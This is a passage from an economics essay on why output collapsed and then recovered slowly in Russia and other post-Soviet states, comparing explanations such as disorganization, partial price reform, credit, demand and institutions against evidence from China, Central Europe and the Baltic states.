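In Russia, some firms formed business associations to take over part of the planners' work. Recanatini and Ryterman (2000), in *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, an earlier version of their World Bank paper, used firm-level data to show that these associations formed spontaneously at the very start of the transition. They also found that the associations softened the first fall in output.

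An association could do this with few resources. A director who needed castings could ask its members who made them, and a supplier that cheated one member risked its reputation with all the others. Unlike Gossnab, an association couldn't order anyone to deliver, so it would have been more useful to a factory that didn't know about a nearby supplier than to one whose only supplier had no steel. The firms that joined may also have been better connected and able to cope on their own, in which case the associations look more effective than they were.

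## Was the loss of supply links the main cause?

In the years when Soviet factories lost their suppliers, they also lost military orders, easy credit and a state that could enforce deliveries. Each of these losses could have reduced output. Blanchard and Kremer offer disorganization as an addition to the other explanations of the collapse. The evidence supports it as an important cause but doesn't establish it as the main one, partly because several of the other causes reduced output by breaking supply links.

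### Half-free prices

*The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) blames partial reform. From 1988, Soviet producers could sell to private firms at whatever price they could get, but to state firms only at the official price.

In a hypothetical example, a sawmill has 100 loads of timber. A state wagon works can turn each load into goods worth 10, but it can legally pay only 4 per load. A private cooperative can make goods worth only 6 from each load, but is free to offer 5. The sawmill sells everything to the cooperative, and output falls from 1,000 to 600. The loss is larger if the wagon works has already bought steel that it can't use without timber.

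Either a complete reform or no reform would have prevented this loss. The wagon works would get the timber by offering slightly more than 6 if prices were free, or at 4 if a planner could punish the sawmill. In Blanchard and Kremer's models, by contrast, buyers can legally offer more, but deals fail because contracts don't bind or because nobody knows what the others have been offered.

Two of the three economists, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), had set out the evidence a year earlier in *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse*. In Moscow in December 1990, market prices were about twice the state price for bricks and cement and almost five times for beef. The head of an oil distribution concern complained that refineries were selling to cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price. Firms also hoarded materials such as steel because, unlike roubles, they kept their value.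 The table compares the first quarters of three years.

| First quarter | Contracted deliveries not made (billion roubles) | Enterprises that broke delivery contracts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 1990 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 1991 | 10 | 24 |

The rise in roubles partly reflects the government's increase in many wholesale prices in January 1991. The rise in the share of enterprises that broke their contracts looks less dramatic next to the 23 percent that did so in 1987, before the reform. Shleifer and Vishny also accept that many suppliers failed to deliver because their own inputs had not arrived, and the figures can't separate these cases from those in which suppliers sold to a higher bidder.

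The evidence from construction is stronger, because building sites need many inputs and had to compete for them with private builders. The industry completed new capacity worth 51 kopecks for each rouble invested in the first quarter of 1990, but only 41 kopecks a year later. Investment was falling, which should have raised the ratio as builders finished older projects.

The partial-reform explanation fits 1988 to 1991 well, but Russia freed most prices in January 1992. Shleifer and Vishny had thought this might reverse the collapse if markets were allowed to work, yet Russian output did not reach its lowest point until 1998. Blanchard and Kremer therefore give partly freed prices only a small role in the later shortages. The earlier damage could still have lasted, because a wagon works that closed in 1990 for lack of timber would not reopen just because it could now pay more for it.

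### When suppliers stopped fearing punishment

The sawmill in the example ignores its planned customer because nobody punishes it. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, Harrison (2002) uses a model of a dictator and a producer to explain why the Soviet state lost the power to punish.

Simple numbers can illustrate his argument. Suppose that hard work takes effort that the producer values at 10, and that the penalty for slacking is 7. A reward of 3 is then enough to make hard work worthwhile. If the extra output is worth 8 to the state, the state gains 5, from which it has to pay for inspectors and accountants. This system can look stable until somebody tests the threat. If producers stop believing in the penalty, the state would have to pay them 10 for output worth 8. It could restore fear by punishing people, but if that costs more than obedience is worth,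 the state gives up and stops checking.

In Harrison's account, strikers tested the threat of punishment in the summer of 1989, and the government gave them concessions instead. Output had risen until then and began to fall in 1990. Subsidies to industry were still in place when the fall began, so Harrison rejects the view that removing them started the collapse.

Supply discipline seems to have weakened before the strikes. According to Shleifer and Vishny's figures, suppliers failed to make deliveries worth 2.8 billion roubles in the second quarter of 1989, compared with 2.2 billion in the whole of 1988. The strikes directly caused little loss of working time. In 1990 they accounted for about 10 million of the 50 million working days that industry and construction officially lost, and the full 50 million came to roughly one day per worker. If the strikes mattered, they did so through what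 everyone else learned from them.

Besides the distortions of Soviet industry, Popov and Sundaram blame bad policy and the collapse of institutions, including governments' ability to collect taxes and enforce contracts. The institutional collapse would help explain why the successor states did worse than Eastern Europe, where governments kept more of that ability.

Belarus's experience suggests that state collapse alone does not explain the fall in output. Popov and Sundaram count Belarus, with Uzbekistan and Estonia, among the exceptions to the general pattern of bad starting conditions, decaying institutions and poor policy. Yet its output fell by 35 percent, almost twice as much as Poland's. The loss of suppliers and customers in other republics is an obvious possible reason for the difference, along with more expensive fuel.

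Harrison doubts that the breakup of trade between republics was decisive. If it had been, he argues, output should have fallen most in the smaller republics that depended on this trade, and he finds very little evidence of that. The national figures partly support him. Russia relied on the other republics less than any of them relied on the rest of the union, but its output fell further than that of Belarus, Kazakhstan or Latvia. This is a good reason to doubt that the new borders caused most of the collapse. It is weaker evidence against disorganization, which also broke links between factories inside Russia.

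### Tight credit, fewer tanks and unwanted tractors

A factory has to pay for materials and wages before it can sell anything, so it needs credit. Calvo and Coricelli (1993), in *Output Collapse in Eastern Europe*, found that, except in Hungary, bank credit fell sharply in real terms after the region's governments moved to reduce inflation. They tested the effect of this fall on 85 branches of Polish industry and could not rule out that it contributed to the drop in output.

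Credit can be tight even while a central bank prints money. If prices quadruple and a factory's bank only doubles its loan, the factory can buy half as much steel as before. This could well have happened in Russia after January 1992, and from 1993 onwards Russian firms named lack of money more often than any other problem. But tight credit can't explain how the collapse began, because in 1990 and 1991, according to Shleifer and Vishny, Soviet enterprises had more cash than they could invest or pay out to their workers.

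Other factories lost their customers. Natkhov and Pyle report that the Russian government cut its budget for buying weapons by 68 percent in January 1992. A tank factory has no other buyers at home, and when it stops production, its suppliers of steel and engines lose a customer too. Civilian machinery was also hard to sell. Nikolai Ryzhkov, one of the last Soviet prime ministers, recalled that capitalist countries took barely 6 percent of Soviet machinery exports. Almost all the rest went to Comecon members. Once they had to pay for Soviet machines in convertible currency, they could buy Western ones instead.

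Weak demand, unlike disorganization, explains why finished goods piled up unsold. But it doesn't explain why output was already falling in 1990, when shops were almost empty, or why nearly half of Russian firms reported shortages of materials in 1992.

Harrison rejects weak demand as a cause. He argues that output fell by 40 percent despite large budget deficits, a growing money supply and high inflation, so supply must have been the constraint. That is a sound objection to the claim that people had too little money to spend, but it doesn't address the claim that they no longer wanted Soviet goods such as tractors.

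Not every factory closure was a loss. Natkhov and Pyle cite an estimate by the economists Gordon Hughes and Paul Hare that a quarter of Soviet manufacturing used inputs worth more than its products, while a third was highly competitive. If only the factories in that first group had closed, manufacturing output would have fallen by about a quarter. Official figures show much larger falls in Russian food processing, civilian machine-building and light industry. Unless the estimate is far too low, factories whose products were worth more than their inputs must also have cut production.

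### Which Russian districts went dark?

Natkhov and Pyle made the most direct attempt to measure several of these causes side by side, comparing Russian districts within the same province. They recorded how many of a district's people worked in manufacturing in 1989, how many military plants it had, and whether its industries were ones in which the Soviet Union exported little. They also calculated Blanchard and Kremer's complexity index for 19 branches of manufacturing and averaged it over each district's factory workers.

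The table uses their estimates to compare districts that differ by one standard deviation in one feature, with the others held fixed. The average district scored 7.5 on the night-light scale in 1992 and 7.2 in 1996.

| Feature of the district | Change in night light, 1992–96 | Change in vote for President Yeltsin, 1991–96 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More manufacturing workers | −0.25 | −3.2 |
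| More military plants | −0.20 | −1.1 |
| Industries with weaker exports | −0.13 | −1.5 |
| More complex industries | +0.07 | −0.7 |

The +0.07 figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Districts with complicated industries turned against Yeltsin slightly more than others, but they did not lose more light. On its face, this is evidence against disorganization as an explanation and for military cuts and uncompetitive industries.

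It is a weak test of complexity, though. The district score is an average across existing manufacturing, so a farming district with one small brickworks can score higher than a city full of engineering plants. The satellite series starts in 1992, when supply links had been breaking for at least two years. Light is also a crude measure, since it fell by about 4 percent on average in four years, while Russian GDP fell by about a fifth in 1993 and 1994 alone.

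The strong effect of manufacturing also has more than one possible explanation. A district with many factories would suffer if nobody wanted their products or if parts stopped arriving. Natkhov and Pyle show convincingly that inherited industry mattered, but they don't show which of its weaknesses caused the harm.

### What Central Europe's experience suggests

Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia also lost their planners and their Comecon customers at the start of the 1990s, but few of their firms reported lasting shortages of materials. Poland's output returned to its old level eleven years before Russia's did.

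On the official figures, Russia's fall was 25 percentage points deeper than Poland's. Broken supply links can explain only part of that difference, because Russia also had a larger arms industry, a weaker state and more decades of central planning, among other disadvantages. Blanchard and Kremer offer two reasons, which they describe as speculative, why the links themselves might have been more fragile. Soviet planners had made the republics specialise more than Poland or Czechoslovakia did, and the republics were further from Western firms that could have replaced lost partners.

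Workers also changed sectors much less in Russia than in Poland or the Czech Republic. Harrison's *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (2003) uses an index of how much employment growth differs across sectors, which is high when some sectors are hiring while others shrink. The index averaged 5.6 percent in Russia in 1991 and 1992. In the early 1990s it was 20.3 percent in Poland and 20.9 percent in the Czech Republic, while in the rich countries of the OECD it was 3.4 percent. Harrison concludes that Russia had a recession without the transformation that was supposed to come with it.

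Slow movement between sectors is good evidence against the benign explanation, mentioned by Blanchard and Kremer, that output fell while workers and firms were moving to better uses. It fits disorganization, in which old supply chains stop before new ones exist. But it is not a reliable sign of broken supply links, because Hungary, where shortages were rare, had a movement index of only 9.0, while Russia's reached 10.0 in 1994.

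### How China kept planned deliveries

A mixture of planning and partial freedom disrupted production in the Soviet Union. China also let its state firms trade outside the plan, but its output grew. *Notes on China* (2005), a set of lecture notes, points out that one might have expected such a mixture to disrupt production.

The Chinese method was dual-track reform, which keeps planned deliveries at planned prices and frees only what firms produce beyond them. Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Reform without Losers*, use a simple model to show how this can raise output without making anyone worse off. In the sawmill example, it would work like this:

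1. The sawmill still has to deliver 100 loads to the wagon works at 4 each, and the wagon works still makes goods worth 1,000.
2. The sawmill can sell any further loads at any price. The cooperative offers up to 6 and an extra load costs 5 to cut, so the sawmill cuts more.
3. The cooperative makes new goods from the extra timber. The wagon works loses nothing, because it still gets its timber at 4 although the market price is higher.

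The cheap timber works like a fixed payment from the sawmill to the wagon works. It doesn't discourage the sawmill from expanding, because the quota stays the same however much it cuts. But if the sawmill can skip its planned deliveries without punishment, the timber goes to the cooperative and output falls to 600 again. Lau and colleagues therefore stress that the state has to keep enforcing the plan.

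Bramall objects in *Chinese Transition Paths* that when a good has two prices, people can profit by buying at the low one and selling at the high one. He accepts that the system may have increased output, but says it created a class of people who grew rich this way, and he traces much of China's inequality to it. In the example, an official who controlled the quota could earn more by reselling timber than the sawmill earned by cutting it.

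From 1988, the Soviet Union's system of state orders also gave it something like two tracks on paper, but it lacked enforcement. China's government kept political control and continued to impose delivery quotas for materials that went to state factories. Blanchard and Kremer add that China was committed to keeping its state firms in business, with subsidies if necessary. Suppliers could therefore expect to deal with the same customers for years, which gave them a reason to deliver even when they had a better offer.

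China's success is weak evidence that two-track reform would have saved Soviet industry, because Chinese supply chains were less likely to break. China was less industrialised, and Mao Zedong had deliberately spread industry over many small factories, so a factory that lost its supplier of castings had a better chance of finding another nearby. China also remained one country with one currency. Its experience shows that loosening a plan doesn't have to cause a collapse, but it doesn't show whether China avoided one mainly because of its enforcement of the plan, its simpler industry or its political unity.

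### Rapid or gradual reform?

If broken links did much of the damage, a government might do better to keep old firms running until new ones can replace them. Blanchard and Kremer's theory offers some support for this. Suppose everyone expects a tractor factory to close within ten years because better private firms will appear. Its suppliers then have less reason to keep supplying it, and the factory may shut down at once, long before those private firms exist. Promising subsidies could keep it running in the meantime.

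The promise of subsidies helps only under certain conditions. If good private firms will appear soon, the subsidies cost more than they save. If private business will take a very long time to grow, suppliers have nowhere else to go, so the factory doesn't need help yet. The subsidies also can't have a known end date. If everybody knows the factory will close at the end of 1999, nobody has a reason to be loyal that year, which removes the reason to be loyal in 1998, and so on back to the present.

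Blanchard and Kremer firmly opposed subsidies because state firms that receive them have less reason to change, and the taxes that pay for them hold back new private firms. Politically, the only way to end subsidies may be to end them all at once. They also thought that by 1997 it was probably too late to restore the old networks in most of the former Soviet Union, although a future reformist government in Cuba or North Korea might still be able to preserve some of its own.

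Shleifer and Vishny called for rapid price reform in 1991, above all for materials and parts. They considered a return to strict planning impossible because the Communist Party and the KGB, which had enforced the plans, had lost most of their power after the failed coup that August. They also advised sending Western aid directly to the republics to make them compete to reform. They warned that trade wars between the republics would be devastating, but thought the breakup might encourage stable prices. The inflation of the next two years suggests they were too hopeful about prices.

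Popov and Sundaram think that rapid reform made the collapse worse. They argue that Gorbachev's reforms failed because the state had grown weak, not because they were gradual, and that Yeltsin's sudden reforms were then catastrophic. They say that countries that freed their markets further did no better once they adjust for starting conditions, but their article is a short commentary and doesn't show the calculations. They add that Russia and China have received similar scores for economic freedom in recent years but have performed very differently, though scores from the 2010s are weak evidence about policy in 1992.

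Åslund, a prominent advocate of rapid reform, drew the opposite conclusion from his revised output figures, which showed that Poland, which had reformed rapidly, did best and that Belarus did worse than Russia. There are serious objections to his revisions, but the electricity estimates alone also show Belarus doing worse than Russia.

In *Whence Reform?*, Dabrowski, Gomulka and Rostowski (2000) criticise how the economist Joseph Stiglitz contrasted China's success with Russia's failure. They say he got important facts about both countries wrong and overlooked a third model, the successful transitions in parts of Central Europe and the Baltic. Even a successful transition could involve a deep recession, as in Latvia, where GDP per head fell by 41 percent.

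Comparing countries can't easily settle the argument. In a review quoted by Natkhov and Pyle, the economists Nauro Campos and Fabrizio Coricelli point out that countries with worse starting conditions probably reformed less and also performed worse, so reform would appear to help even if it made no difference. Natkhov and Pyle avoid this problem by comparing districts under the same policies, but this means their study can't show which policies were better.

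The choice in January 1992 was also limited by the loss of central control. Gradual reform on the Chinese model needed a government that could still force suppliers to deliver, and by then no government had that power across the whole former Soviet Union. The case for gradual reform is stronger for 1988, when planners could still punish suppliers, or for a single republic that kept more control, such as Belarus.

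### Which causes compete, and which reinforce one another?

Weak demand and missing inputs are competing explanations for the same lost output. If a tractor factory stopped because it had no engines, low demand did not cause the lost production, but the shortage hardly mattered if nobody would have bought the tractors. In the Russian surveys, shortages of materials were the most common complaint only in 1991. By 1992 slightly more firms named weak demand than shortages, and from 1993 the most common complaint was lack of money.

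Most of the other causes reinforced one another. The sawmill stopped supplying the wagon works only because the law kept the works from paying more and nobody punished the sawmill. Either free prices or enforcement alone would have saved output worth 400. Attributing the full 400 to price controls and again to the lack of enforcement would put the total damage at 800, twice what was lost. Any attempt to assign each cause a percentage of the Soviet collapse has the same problem.

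Broken links also spread losses that had begun elsewhere. When the Russian government stopped buying tanks, the tank factory could no longer pay its steel mill. The mill then had less money for coal and ore, so its civilian customers could run short of steel even though demand for their own products had not changed. Tight credit made this worse. If the mill had been able to borrow for six months, it might have found other buyers before it had to cut production.

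## Why did recovery take so long?

After January 1992, Russian factories were free to look for better suppliers, yet output did not reach its lowest point until 1998. One likely reason is that a factory without reliable partners has little incentive to buy new machines. Its equipment wears out while it searches for a partner, so it has less to offer when it finds one.

### Waiting for a partner before investing

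Roland and Verdier (1999) model this delay in *Transition and the output fall*. They assume that investment is specific to a partner, as when an engine plant buys tools for one tractor maker's engine. A firm therefore invests only after it has found a partner it expects to keep. Once prices are freed, firms can find better partners, so they leave their old ones and all start searching at the same time. Output may then fall because old links break, investment drops, and firms do not replace equipment as it wears out.

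*Growth in Transition* (Campos and Coricelli, 2002) explains that in this model, a firm's chance of finding a good match also falls as more firms search, because many of them are bad partners.

This example uses invented numbers to show the order of events. Suppose 100 firms each produce 10 units a year with the partners the planners gave them, and all of them start searching for new partners in year 1. A searching firm uses makeshift suppliers and produces 6 units at first, but its output drops by a tenth each year because it doesn't replace worn equipment. Every year, one in ten of the searching firms finds a lasting partner, invests, and produces 12 units a year from the next year on.

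| Year | Firms searching | Output of each | Firms with a lasting new partner | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 6.0 | 0 | 600 |
| 2 | 90 | 5.4 | 10 | 606 |
| 3 | 81 | 4.9 | 19 | 622 |
| 5 | 66 | 3.9 | 34 | 671 |
| 10 | 39 | 2.3 | 61 | 825 |
| 18 | 17 | 1.0 | 83 | 1,017 |

Output drops by 40 percent at once and then hardly changes for two years, because the wear on old machines cancels most of what the first matched firms add. Output doesn't pass its old level until year 18, but would have passed it in year 12 if the searching firms had maintained their equipment. The crowding delays recovery more than the wear does. If one searching firm in five found a partner each year instead of one in ten, output would return to its old level in year 8, even with the wear.

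Roland and Verdier find that dual-track reform may avoid the fall, since the old partners keep trading while firms look for new ones.

If Russian firms searched for new partners as little as Ickes says, there may have been no crowd of firms searching at once. But the argument about investment doesn't depend on a crowd. A director who keeps buying from a steel mill that may close next year has just as little reason to buy a new press as one who is still looking for a mill.

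Investment figures give the model mixed support. The table shows investment in buildings and equipment as a share of GDP, averaged by Campos and Coricelli over groups of countries.

| Group | 1990 | 1991 | 1994 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Slovenia | 24.0% | 22.5% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 24.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Russia, Ukraine, Belarus | 24.6% | 21.9% | 26.2% | 21.0% |
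| Caucasus and Central Asia | 28.7% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 19.1% |

In the Baltic states, investment's share of GDP fell sharply and then recovered, as the model predicts. In Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, the share held up through the worst years and fell only after 1994. Investment still shrank in those years, but along with GDP rather than ahead of it. Campos and Coricelli also note that investment rates fell less than they usually do in a Western recession caused by weak demand. For these three countries, missing investment explains the slow recovery better than it explains the collapse.

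Russia's GDP was 43 percent lower in 1998 than in 1990. If its investment rate changed in line with the average for the three countries, Russia spent a little under half as much on buildings and equipment in 1998 as in 1990.

In *Industry Evolution and Transition*, Atkeson and Kehoe (1993) built a model in which the best possible transition begins with a large drop in output and a long pause in investment. Replacing old enterprises with new ones that use better technology is costly in the model, but worth it. Russia in the 1990s doesn't fit this model well, because its workers moved between sectors far less than those in Poland or the Czech Republic.

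### What the idle years cost

Growth accounting estimates how much of a fall in output came from having fewer workers and machines. Economists add up the weighted changes in labour and capital and attribute the rest of the fall to productivity. Mark De Broeck and Vincent Koen's estimates for 1991 to 1997, reprinted by Campos and Coricelli, use weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital.

| Country | Output (average change per year) | Part due to labour and capital | Part due to productivity |
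|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | −7.0% | −1.6% | −5.4% |
| Ukraine | −12.5% | −1.3% | −11.2% |
| Belarus | −4.5% | −1.2% | −3.3% |
| Kazakhstan | −6.8% | −2.1% | −4.7% |

On paper, Russia's labour and capital shrank by 1.6 percent a year, or about 11 percent over the seven years to 1997, while output fell by about 40 percent. Ukraine lost even less labour and capital but far more output.

"Productivity" is a misleading name for the remainder because De Broeck and Koen did not correct for short hours or idle capacity. Their estimates count an unused press as capital and a welder who works two days a week as a full worker. Much of the lost productivity was probably idleness, which is the easiest kind of loss to reverse.

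But a machine listed on a firm's books may not work. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, writes that mass privatisation in Russia and the Czech Republic unexpectedly led to asset-stripping, in which the people who control a firm sell off or take whatever is valuable in it. He adds that managers did less of this before privatisation than many economists had feared, and that some had begun to reorganise their plants to attract investors.

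Equipment was probably lost to ordinary ageing more often than to theft. Campos and Coricelli report that in the early years investment fell below the level needed to replace worn-out capital. At a wear rate of 5 percent a year, a plant that replaces nothing for six years loses about a quarter of its equipment. Not all of this loss was harmful, because Campos and Coricelli also think that much of the inherited equipment was useless in a market open to foreign competition.

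Skills are harder to measure. Campos and Coricelli say that workers in the former Soviet Union stayed with state firms for years because there were hardly any unemployment benefits. This kept teams together, at least on the payroll, but they warn that the most productive workers may have been the first to leave. An engine plant that kept 950 of its 1,000 staff but lost the 50 who designed its engines and set up its machines would have shrunk by only 5 percent. It could go on making the old engine for a while, but it couldn't develop a new one or easily adapt the old one when a part changed. School enrolment also fell, so there were fewer trained people to replace those who left.

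The growth accounts limit estimates of how far the recorded stock of labour and capital shrank, but not estimates of how much know-how was lost. A plant that had been idle for two years could often have restarted with new orders and some repairs, while one that had lost its designers and best machinists needed new people as well as new suppliers. The accounts don't distinguish between these two kinds of plant.

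### The trap of simple production

Unreliable suppliers can also affect what a firm chooses to make. *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues, 2017) shows how an economy can get stuck making simple things. The paper models poor economies in general and does not study the Soviet case.

Each firm in the model picks a product that needs τ inputs and lines up m suppliers. It succeeds if at least τ of them deliver, so m − τ is its number of spare suppliers. Let F be the share of firms that can currently deliver, and P the resulting chance that a firm succeeds. Reliability then changes over time as follows:

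change in F = P − F(1 + ε)

Here ε is a small rate of accidents such as fires. If firms succeed more often than their suppliers currently do, reliability improves. Products with more inputs are worth more, but each supplier costs something to find and keep. Firms choose τ and m to maximise

P × τ^β − α × m

With the values that Brummitt and colleagues use for illustration (α = 0.1, β = 0.4, ε = 0.001), the best choices work out like this:

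| Share of suppliers that deliver | Inputs in the chosen product | Suppliers lined up | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 93% |
| 90% | 6 | 8 | 96% |

When half of all suppliers deliver, firms make a product with one input and keep two spare suppliers for it, though a product with two inputs and six suppliers would earn practically the same. When only 8 percent deliver, relying on suppliers isn't worthwhile, so each firm makes what it can by itself. No one then has a reason to become a reliable supplier, and the economy stays poor.

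With these values, an economy is trapped only if fewer than about 11 percent of its suppliers deliver. In all the other rows, firms succeed more often than their suppliers do, so reliability rises. Making simple products for a time is part of the recovery, and firms move on to more complicated ones as reliability improves.

State firms, though, inherited complicated products, often with one supplier for each part. Suppose every firm needs four inputs and has exactly four suppliers, and that 90 percent of firms can deliver. In the next round only 66 percent succeed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), then 19 percent, and after that almost none. If each firm had two spare suppliers, 98 percent would succeed in the first round, and the share would keep rising.

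Brummitt and colleagues find a milder form of the same problem when firms try to make products that need two more inputs than they should, while keeping the same number of spares. An economy in which about half of firms can deliver may slide into the trap if firms keep doing this for long enough. On this reasoning, a tractor factory in 1993 might have done better to make wheelbarrows for a few years, but the switch would have been slow because its assembly lines were built for tractors and its workers were trained on them.

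In this simplified model, there are no prices, all firms choose equally complicated products, and they draw new suppliers at random each time. In a variant where firms tend to keep suppliers that work, as Russian firms tried to do, the economy is less likely to fall into the trap.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Brummitt and colleagues predict that firms hold the largest reserves of materials in economies of middling complexity. They find this pattern across 95 countries, but it accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences in reserves between countries. They also describe the case of drip irrigation, which worked very well in Israel. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where repairs and clean water at the right pressure were hard to get, the equipment failed block by block and many farmers went back to watering from furrows.

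### Did post-Soviet industry become simpler?

Some evidence from earlier years is consistent with firms, or whole countries, retreating to products they could make without many partners. Output of goods with many inputs fell further than output of simple ones, and exports of raw materials and metals led the recovery in most of the region.

Industry had to shrink relative to services whether or not suppliers failed, because planners everywhere had built too many factories and too few shops. Its falling share of GDP therefore adds little support to the supply explanation. According to Campos and Coricelli's averages, that share fell from 47 percent in 1990 to 39 percent in 1998 in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. It fell further, from 47 to 32 percent, in Central and Eastern Europe and the Baltic states, where supply was more reliable and output recovered sooner.

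Ordinary trade is a simpler explanation for the shift to raw materials. Foreigners would pay dollars for Russian oil and aluminium, but few of them wanted Russian tractors. To tell whether unreliable supply also played a part, one would need to find factories that could have sold their old product but switched to a simpler one because parts kept failing to arrive. National averages can't identify those factories. It seems likely that post-Soviet production became simpler, but it is a guess that unreliable supply kept it simple.

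### Why the Baltic states turned round sooner

Latvia is a useful comparison, because its output fell about as far as Russia's but reached its lowest point five years earlier.

Roland thinks differences in the ability to enforce laws and protect property were a major reason Central Europe recovered while Russia kept declining. Countries that hoped to join the European Union had to adopt its rules, and the prospect of membership made voters and governments stick with painful reforms. Russia had no such prospect. It passed many of the necessary laws, often with help from prominent foreign scholars, but enforced them badly. Roland adds that the businessmen who had gained most from privatisation became powerful enough to block tax reform and better law enforcement.

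Campos and Coricelli's figures show how far the paths diverged.

| | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law score in 1989 (out of 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Rule of law score in 1998 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Foreign direct investment per head, 1988–99 | $924 | $91 |
| Exports going to industrial countries, 1990 | 6% | 22% |
| Exports going to industrial countries, 1998 | 55% | 27% |

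The last two rows show how quickly firms found new customers, so they come closest to measuring what Roland and Verdier's model describes. Within eight years, Baltic firms had replaced much of their old trade, while firms in the three larger countries had hardly begun to do so.

It is less clear that better laws caused this. The scores rely partly on the judgment of experts, who may give higher marks to countries that are doing well. The Baltic states are also small and close to Scandinavia and Germany, so a modest number of Western buyers could make a large difference. The rapid growth that began in Russia in 1999 is also hard to explain if law was the main obstacle there, because the score for Russia and its two neighbours had not changed since 1992.

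Lack of trust may have made the slump self-reinforcing. Campos and Coricelli review models in which widespread barter and unpaid bills start as a response to tight credit and then cause further trouble. A new firm that wants to sell brake pads for money can't easily enter a market where buyers pay in tyres or don't pay at all. Old firms then keep trading with each other because nobody else will trade with them, and the old industrial structure survives without working any better.

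Weak competition could also have kept output low. Roland cites work by Li on chains of monopolies, in which each firm adds its own mark-up to the price it pays. Suppose customers would take 100 tractors if they were free and one fewer for each extra rouble of the price, and that production costs nothing. A single monopolist charges 50 roubles and sells 50 tractors. If a monopoly engine maker supplies a monopoly tractor works, sales fall to 25, and a third monopoly in the chain cuts them to 12 or 13. This loss lasts until a competitor or an importer appears, whereas the losses from searching fade with time. How much it mattered in Russia depends on how many true monopolies there were, and Brown and colleagues found few.

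Other models suggest that governments may have closed old factories too fast. Campos and Coricelli describe one by Castanheira and Roland in which new private firms need savings to grow. Closing a state firm early reduces people's incomes and therefore their savings, so the new firms grow more slowly and the whole transition may take longer. In a model by Aghion and Blanchard, the cost of supporting the unemployed raises taxes on the new firms, which also slows their growth. This is a real danger, but Russia did not often run into it, since its firms cut jobs much less than they cut output.

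### What brought growth back after 1998

In August 1998, the Russian government stopped paying part of its debt and let the rouble fall. Popov blames the government for causing the crisis by keeping the rouble overvalued from 1995. According to the Carnegie Endowment (1999), prices rose by 38 percent in September alone, industrial production fell by 15 percent, and the International Monetary Fund expected GDP to fall by another 9 percent in 1999. Instead, industry recovered month by month. The Jamestown Foundation's *Double Whammy* gives early estimates of 8 percent growth in industrial output in 1999 and 9 percent in 2000, with GDP up by 3.5 and 7.7 percent.

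The most obvious cause of the recovery was the cheap rouble. After the crisis, a dollar cost five times as many roubles as before. If the dollar went from 6 roubles to 30, a $20 pair of imported boots would go from 120 roubles to 600. A Russian factory that needed 200 roubles to make a similar pair could not have competed before the crisis, but afterwards it could sell boots at a profit even if its own costs doubled. The Carnegie Endowment reports that imports halved at once, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that they were still down by around 40 percent in 1999 and 2000.

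The effect was limited because people who switched from imported goods, such as Italian boots, to Russian ones also bought less overall. Brookings' *The virtual economy and economic recovery in Russia* reports that household incomes in 1999 were only about 75 percent of their 1995 level.

Factories had plenty of spare capacity with which to take advantage of the cheap rouble. Output grew by 8 and then 9 percent, or about 18 percent in two years. Russia had been investing less and less, so it can hardly have built that much new capacity so quickly, and most of the increase probably came from idle machines and workers. This fits the growth accounts, in which Russia had kept most of its recorded labour and capital. But the devaluation also made a German machine tool five times as expensive in roubles, which made it harder for factories to replace their old equipment.

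Energy helped in two ways. World oil prices were rising, so exporters earned more dollars per barrel, and they also got more roubles for each dollar. At home, Russian factories still paid heavily subsidised prices for fuel and power, which were lower than those their foreign competitors paid. The Institute for the Economy in Transition (2000) found the revival in industries that exported or competed with imports, as one would expect from these conditions. But oil can't fully explain the region's recovery, because output in Ukraine, which imported much of its gas, also stopped falling after 1999. Orders from a recovering Russia may have been part of the reason.

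Russian industry was already growing by 1999, before firms had gone back to paying each other in money. They still bartered about the same share of their sales that year as in 1996. The spread of money payments from exporters to their suppliers, and then to those firms' own suppliers, probably kept the recovery going rather than starting it. Money payments would also have helped new firms, which had no old partners to barter with.

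New firms took longer to make a difference than the exchange rate or oil did. Many of them were in trade and other services, where a business needs few suppliers and little equipment. Services in the CIS rose from about 35 percent of GDP in 1990 to 47 percent in 1996, according to Campos and Coricelli's averages. Part of that increase occurred because industry shrank more than services did.

The Jamestown Foundation estimates that Russian GDP in 2000, after two years of growth, was still only about 64 percent of its 1990 level, up from 57 percent at its lowest point. Restarting idle plants raised output quickly at first, but GDP did not return to its 1990 level until 2007.

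### Output came back, but many old industries did not

GDP counts a rouble earned from oil or mobile phones the same as a rouble earned from tractors, so GDP can return to its old level while an industry that once dominated a city stays closed.

On average, industry made up 47 percent of GDP in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus in 1990 and 39 percent in 1998. If Russia had matched those averages and its share had stayed at 39 percent until 2007, when its GDP returned to the 1990 level, its industry would still have produced about 17 percent less that year than in 1990. This probably understates the loss in manufacturing, because the figures include oil and gas, which did much better than machinery or clothing.

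Poland also recovered without rebuilding the industry it had under central planning, and this is not generally considered a failure. Its GDP returned to its 1989 level early, in 1996, by which time industry's share in Poland and its neighbours had dropped from 48 to 35 percent. The slow recovery of Russian GDP is a separate question from the disappearance of particular Soviet industries, because a country can regain its output without ever rebuilding the industries it lost.

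Growth in other sectors does least for customers who need a product with no substitute. If a railway needs a pump from a closed plant, a boom in retail trade helps only by letting it afford an imported one. If nobody abroad makes a pump that fits, someone has to design it again, possibly without the original designers, who may have left engineering in 1993 to sell clothes at a market.

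## Does it matter whether all suppliers fail at once or only some?

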